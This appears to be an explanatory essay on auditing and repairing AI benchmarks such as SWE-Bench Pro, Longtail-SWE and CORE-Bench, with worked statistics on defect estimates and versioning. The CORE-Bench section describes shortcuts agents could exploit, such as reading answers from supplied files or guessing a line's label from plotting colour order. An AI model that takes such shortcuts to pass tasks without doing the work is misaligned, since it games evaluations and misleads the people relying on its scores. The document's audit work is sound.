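| Benchmark | Flawed tasks | What reviewers may edit | Final judge | When the work stops |
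|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (2024) | Discarded | Nothing | The strictest of three developers | After one review |
| FrontierOR | Repaired | Every part of the task | An expert in the subfield | When the whole checklist passes |
| SWE-Bench Pro V2 | Repaired or discarded | Descriptions and grading files, but almost no tests | Engineers | After three rounds and a final review |
| Longtail-SWE | Repaired where possible | Tests, and additions to descriptions | Three models, then people working with models | When all three models accept, plus a final audit |
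| HLE-Verified | Repaired or set aside as uncertain | Question, answer key and rationale | Experts | After two stages |

### What each rule costs

Discarding a task is quick and can't introduce a new fault. The loss of precision depends on how many tasks are left, because the uncertainty of a score shrinks with the square root of their number. Removing 89 of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 tasks widened its confidence intervals by only about 7%. If Longtail-SWE had kept only the 68 of its 202 tasks that would also have passed the older filters, its intervals would have been 72% wider, and it would have had about five tasks per language.

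Anyone allowed to loosen a test can turn almost any failure into a pass, so leaving the tests alone protects builders from their own optimism. Builders must then make repairs in the task description. When a test needs a particular function name, they must add that name to the description, which leaves the solver one less decision to make. Rewording the description can't fix a test that is too weak, and V2's builders discarded 33 of the 34 tasks they classified as having insufficient tests.

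Builders who edit tests can add a missing check or accept several names instead of requiring one. They then need evidence that the new tests still reject wrong solutions, which they could get by keeping a few plausible wrong solutions for each task and running the tests on them after every change.

Zhai and colleagues leave the final verdict to experts and treat models' answers only as evidence, since several models can share a mistake. Their prompts also let a model abstain. The model that compares three proposed repairs can choose one or none, and it is instructed to leave an answer empty rather than invent one.

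People can be unreliable judges too. In the audit of Longtail-SWE's judges, two engineers working separately agreed only slightly more often than chance. Models are also cheap enough to recheck a task after every edit, which would be very expensive with engineers because a task needs four rounds on average. It seems sensible to use models during repair and then have people who took no part in it check the result.

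A fixed number of rounds makes the amount of work predictable, but some tasks will still have known defects at the end. Builders then have to discard them or, as in HLE-Verified, label them as uncertain. Continuing until every reviewer accepts avoids this problem, but it gives a defective task more chances to be accepted. Suppose a reviewer overlooks a defect 10% of the time, independently at each review, and the repairs never fix it. The chance that the task has been accepted is 10% after one review and 1 − 0.9⁵ = 41% after five.

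*Longtail-SWE* reduces this risk by requiring three judges to accept, though its longest repair took 14 rounds. A final reviewer helps most if their objection removes the task, because another edit would only give it another chance to pass.

### Audits that start from failures

Audits that begin with models' failures find many wrong rejections but few wrong acceptances, since a wrong acceptance looks like any other success.

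A hypothetical benchmark of 100 tasks shows how auditing only a model's failures can distort its score. Ten tasks reject every solution, ten accept every solution, and the other 80 work properly. A model that can solve 70% of the tasks in each group passes 56 of the 80 working tasks and all ten that accept everything, so it scores 66%, four points too low. An auditor who studies only its failures repairs the ten tasks that reject everything. The model now passes seven of those, which raises its score to 73%, three points too high. The score would reach 70% only if the auditor also repaired the ten tasks that accept everything.

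Scores rose after the published repairs to Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath, and most rose after those to Terminal-Bench. By contrast, when Yu and colleagues looked for wrong solutions that had passed SWE-bench Verified, the top agent's score fell by more than 16 points. If the repairs were sound, a rise in scores shows that some tasks were too harsh, but not that the benchmark as a whole was.

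The imbalance matters less for questions with a precise answer key. If the key is 4,096 and the right answer is 4,095, the key rejects every correct response but accepts only one wrong number. A lax checker for a program, however, may accept thousands of different wrong solutions, so auditors should examine a random sample of passes as well as the failures.

### Models that help to build their own test

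A model that writes or repairs tasks may have an advantage when it is later tested on them, because the wording and the checker may reflect its interpretations. A model that only supplies failed attempts for an audit can also benefit.

The rankings give mixed evidence on whether models benefit when they or their developers help build a benchmark. Claude models lead FrontierOR, which Claude helped to build, and Claude Opus 5 leads V2 after its failed attempts helped the builders find unfair tasks. But Kimi K3 came only fifth on Longtail-SWE after preparing the test environments and serving as one of the three judges. Qwen's developer produced HLE-Verified, but Qwen gained no more from the repairs than its competitors did. This evidence doesn't settle the question, because nobody knows how the models would have ranked on tasks built without them.

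In one experiment, *FrontierOR* replaced Claude's descriptions of 20 tasks with ones by Codex. Claude Opus 4.6 improved by one to five points on three measures and fell by five points on the main one. The experiment used tasks chosen because Opus had already done well on them, so some decline was likely even with the original wording.

They also report this test only for Opus, so we can't tell whether the new wording helped or hurt other models. A better test would give both versions to models from both developers. Suppose Claude scores 60% on Claude's descriptions and 56% on GPT's, while GPT scores 50% and 51%. Claude's lead would then shrink from ten points with its own wording to five with GPT's.

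Helping to build a benchmark can also put a model at a disadvantage. *Longtail-SWE* used Qwen 3.8 27B's attempts to determine which tasks were hard enough to include, which removed tasks that suited Qwen. Qwen's published score is based on new attempts, but the builders warn that it may still be biased.

### Estimating the number of remaining defects

Ecologists can estimate how many fish live in a lake by marking one catch, releasing it and counting the marked fish in a second catch. If 28% of the second catch has marks, the first catch was probably about 28% of the lake's fish. This method, called capture-recapture, gives the formula

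*N* ≈ *n*₁*n*₂/*m*,

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the sizes of the two catches, *m* is the number of fish in both, and *N* is the estimated total.

Two audits of the same benchmark can serve as the two catches. Dan and colleagues don't make this calculation, but the numbers from V2's audits can illustrate it. The artifact audit, which compared the texts of each task, flagged 161 tasks. The failure audit, which studied failed attempts, flagged 54, and 15 tasks were in both groups. The formula gives 161 × 54/15, or about 580 defective tasks out of 731.

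That would be 79% of the benchmark, compared with the roughly 30% that OpenAI estimated. This estimate is almost certainly too high, partly because the two audits were good at finding different defects. Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks whose tests are too strict and 100 whose tests are too weak. An audit that compares texts finds 20 of the strict ones and 60 of the weak ones, while an audit that studies failures finds 50 of the strict ones and none of the weak ones. We would expect both audits to find the same ten tasks, so the formula gives 80 × 50/10 = 400, twice the true number.

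The flags were also unconfirmed, and engineers later rejected about a quarter of them. Two unrelated methods will seldom wrongly flag the same task, so false flags increase each audit's count but add little to the overlap. If a quarter of each audit's flags were wrong and all 15 shared flags were right, the estimate would fall from 580 to about 326. The estimate is also unstable because the overlap is small. With 20 shared tasks instead of 15, the uncorrected estimate would be 435.

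Capture-recapture can also underestimate the number of defects if some are obvious to both auditors and others are invisible to both, because their findings will then overlap heavily. The method works best when the two auditors search independently for the same kind of defect and count only confirmed cases.

Checking a random sample of the finished tasks gives a firmer answer. If a share *p* of the tasks is defective, the chance that *n* random tasks are all sound is about (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the largest share that is still reasonably compatible with a clean sample, we set this chance to 5%:

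(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If independent reviewers check 60 random tasks and find no defects, the 95% upper bound on the defect rate is 3/60, or 5%. For V2, that would mean at most about 32 defective tasks out of 642. Lowering the bound to 1% would require checking 300 random tasks and finding no defects.

This calculation assumes that the reviewers notice every defect in the sample. If they notice only three-quarters, roughly the rate for each engineer in the Longtail-SWE audit, the bound for 60 tasks rises from 5% to 6.7%. At two hours per task, about what V2's engineers spent per flag, auditing 60 tasks would take 120 hours, a modest amount of work for a benchmark that many companies use.

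### CORE-Bench: defects that weaker agents never reached

Even a random audit can miss defects that nobody has thought to look for. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes how the number of known defects in one benchmark, CORE-Bench Hard, grew as agents improved. The benchmark has 45 tasks based on published research in computer science, medicine and the social sciences. An agent receives a paper's code and data and a short guide to them. It must install the right software, run the code and answer questions about the results, such as which line in a chart is highest.

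Early agents often failed because they couldn't resolve conflicts between software versions, so they never got as far as the questions. Later, the researcher Nicholas Carlini submitted an agent based on Claude Code that scored close to the maximum after manual correction of a few grading errors. Nadgir and colleagues then examined the logs of their best-performing agents, including those of successful attempts:

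- For failed attempts, they looked for signs that the agent had done the task correctly.
- For successful attempts, they checked whether the agent had really reproduced the paper's results and made the right calculation.
- For all attempts, they checked whether the agent could have taken the answer from a file supplied with the task.

Language models flagged suspicious logs, and people inspected every flagged task and every failure. They found errors in 15 tasks. Seven had faulty grading, which in one case rejected an unrounded number because the answer key was rounded. Four were unsolvable, three had faulty or unclear questions, and one had an answer key that gave the lowest value in a chart when the question asked for the highest.

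Four of the 15 also contained a shortcut, as did another 16 tasks that had no such error. In one task, an agent had to give the label of the blue line in a plot, and could guess it from the order in which the plotting software assigns colours. In another, an agent could get the answer by counting rows in a supplied file, without reproducing anything. An audit of failures alone would probably have missed most of these 16.

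Of the 45 tasks, 31 (69%) had an error or a shortcut. Nadgir and colleagues removed 16, edited 15 and added 10. This left 39 tasks in CORE-Bench v1.1, and the best agent solved all of them.

Stronger agents can help expose defects that weaker agents would miss. While building one task, the original team ran the paper's code three times and got the same answer each time. When several capable agents later gave a different answer without any visible mistake, the researchers ran the code twice more and found that the result varied from run to run. Weak agents wouldn't have revealed this, because an agent that can't run the code produces no result to compare.

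Some defects could have been found without better agents. Someone checking the answer key against the chart could have noticed that the key gave the lowest value, and a search of the supplied files could have revealed some of the shortcuts. Nadgir and colleagues are more convincing about faults that appear only after a long series of steps, where builders can't easily foresee what an agent will try.

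They also built a second set of tasks, mostly from physics, engineering and economics. They started with 30 tasks, removed 12 and added six, which left 24. After studying the failures of 12 more agents, they removed another five, about a fifth of the tasks that had passed the first audit, and changed the grading of one. The team plans to keep updating both sets as it finds new problems.

### Versions, old scores and records of changes

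Developers often replace a benchmark once the best models approach the maximum score, as OpenAI did when it moved from SWE-bench Verified to SWE-Bench Pro. Nadgir and colleagues argue for maintaining old benchmarks because they can still measure things other than accuracy. On CORE-Bench v1.1, for example, GPT-5.3-Codex matched the 97.4% score of GPT-5.4 at its high reasoning setting and cost about 60% less. Another reason to maintain old benchmarks is that a new one brings new defects, which developers have to find from scratch, as happened with SWE-Bench Pro.

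If models have memorised the answers, correcting the tests won't undo that. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) recommends regular updates, including hidden sets of questions that change over time. These updates make memorisation less useful, but they make scores from different dates harder to compare.

Every change that can affect a score needs a new version number. Suppose an agent passed 36 of the original 45 CORE-Bench tasks, or 80%. If 12 of its passes were among the 16 removed tasks, it has 24 passes on the remaining 29. If corrected grading then turns two of its failures into passes, it has 26 of 29, or about 90%. Its score has risen by about ten points, though its answers are the same. Without version numbers, a reader could easily mistake the increase for progress.

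Builders can update some old results without running the agent again, as in Longtail-SWE's repair loop. They can drop removed tasks from the total and apply new grading rules to stored answers, but reworded and added questions need new attempts. Re-grading is possible only if builders keep each agent's answers and its grade on each task, because an overall score can't be corrected task by task. Dan and colleagues advise maintainers to number their versions and release all grades.

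Rerunning an old model may not reproduce the original conditions. With the same GPT-5.1 model, one version of the Codex agent program scored about 40% higher on CORE-Bench v1.1 than a later version, which ran fewer commands and wrote much less. A published result should therefore identify the agent program and its version as well as the model and benchmark.

A public record of changes should include the old and new text of each task, the defect, the evidence for it and the reviewer's decision. Other researchers can then check whether a repair was justified, or recalculate scores without the changes they dispute. They can also use the confirmed defects to test new audit tools. Task Verification Bench uses corrections to coding benchmarks in this way.
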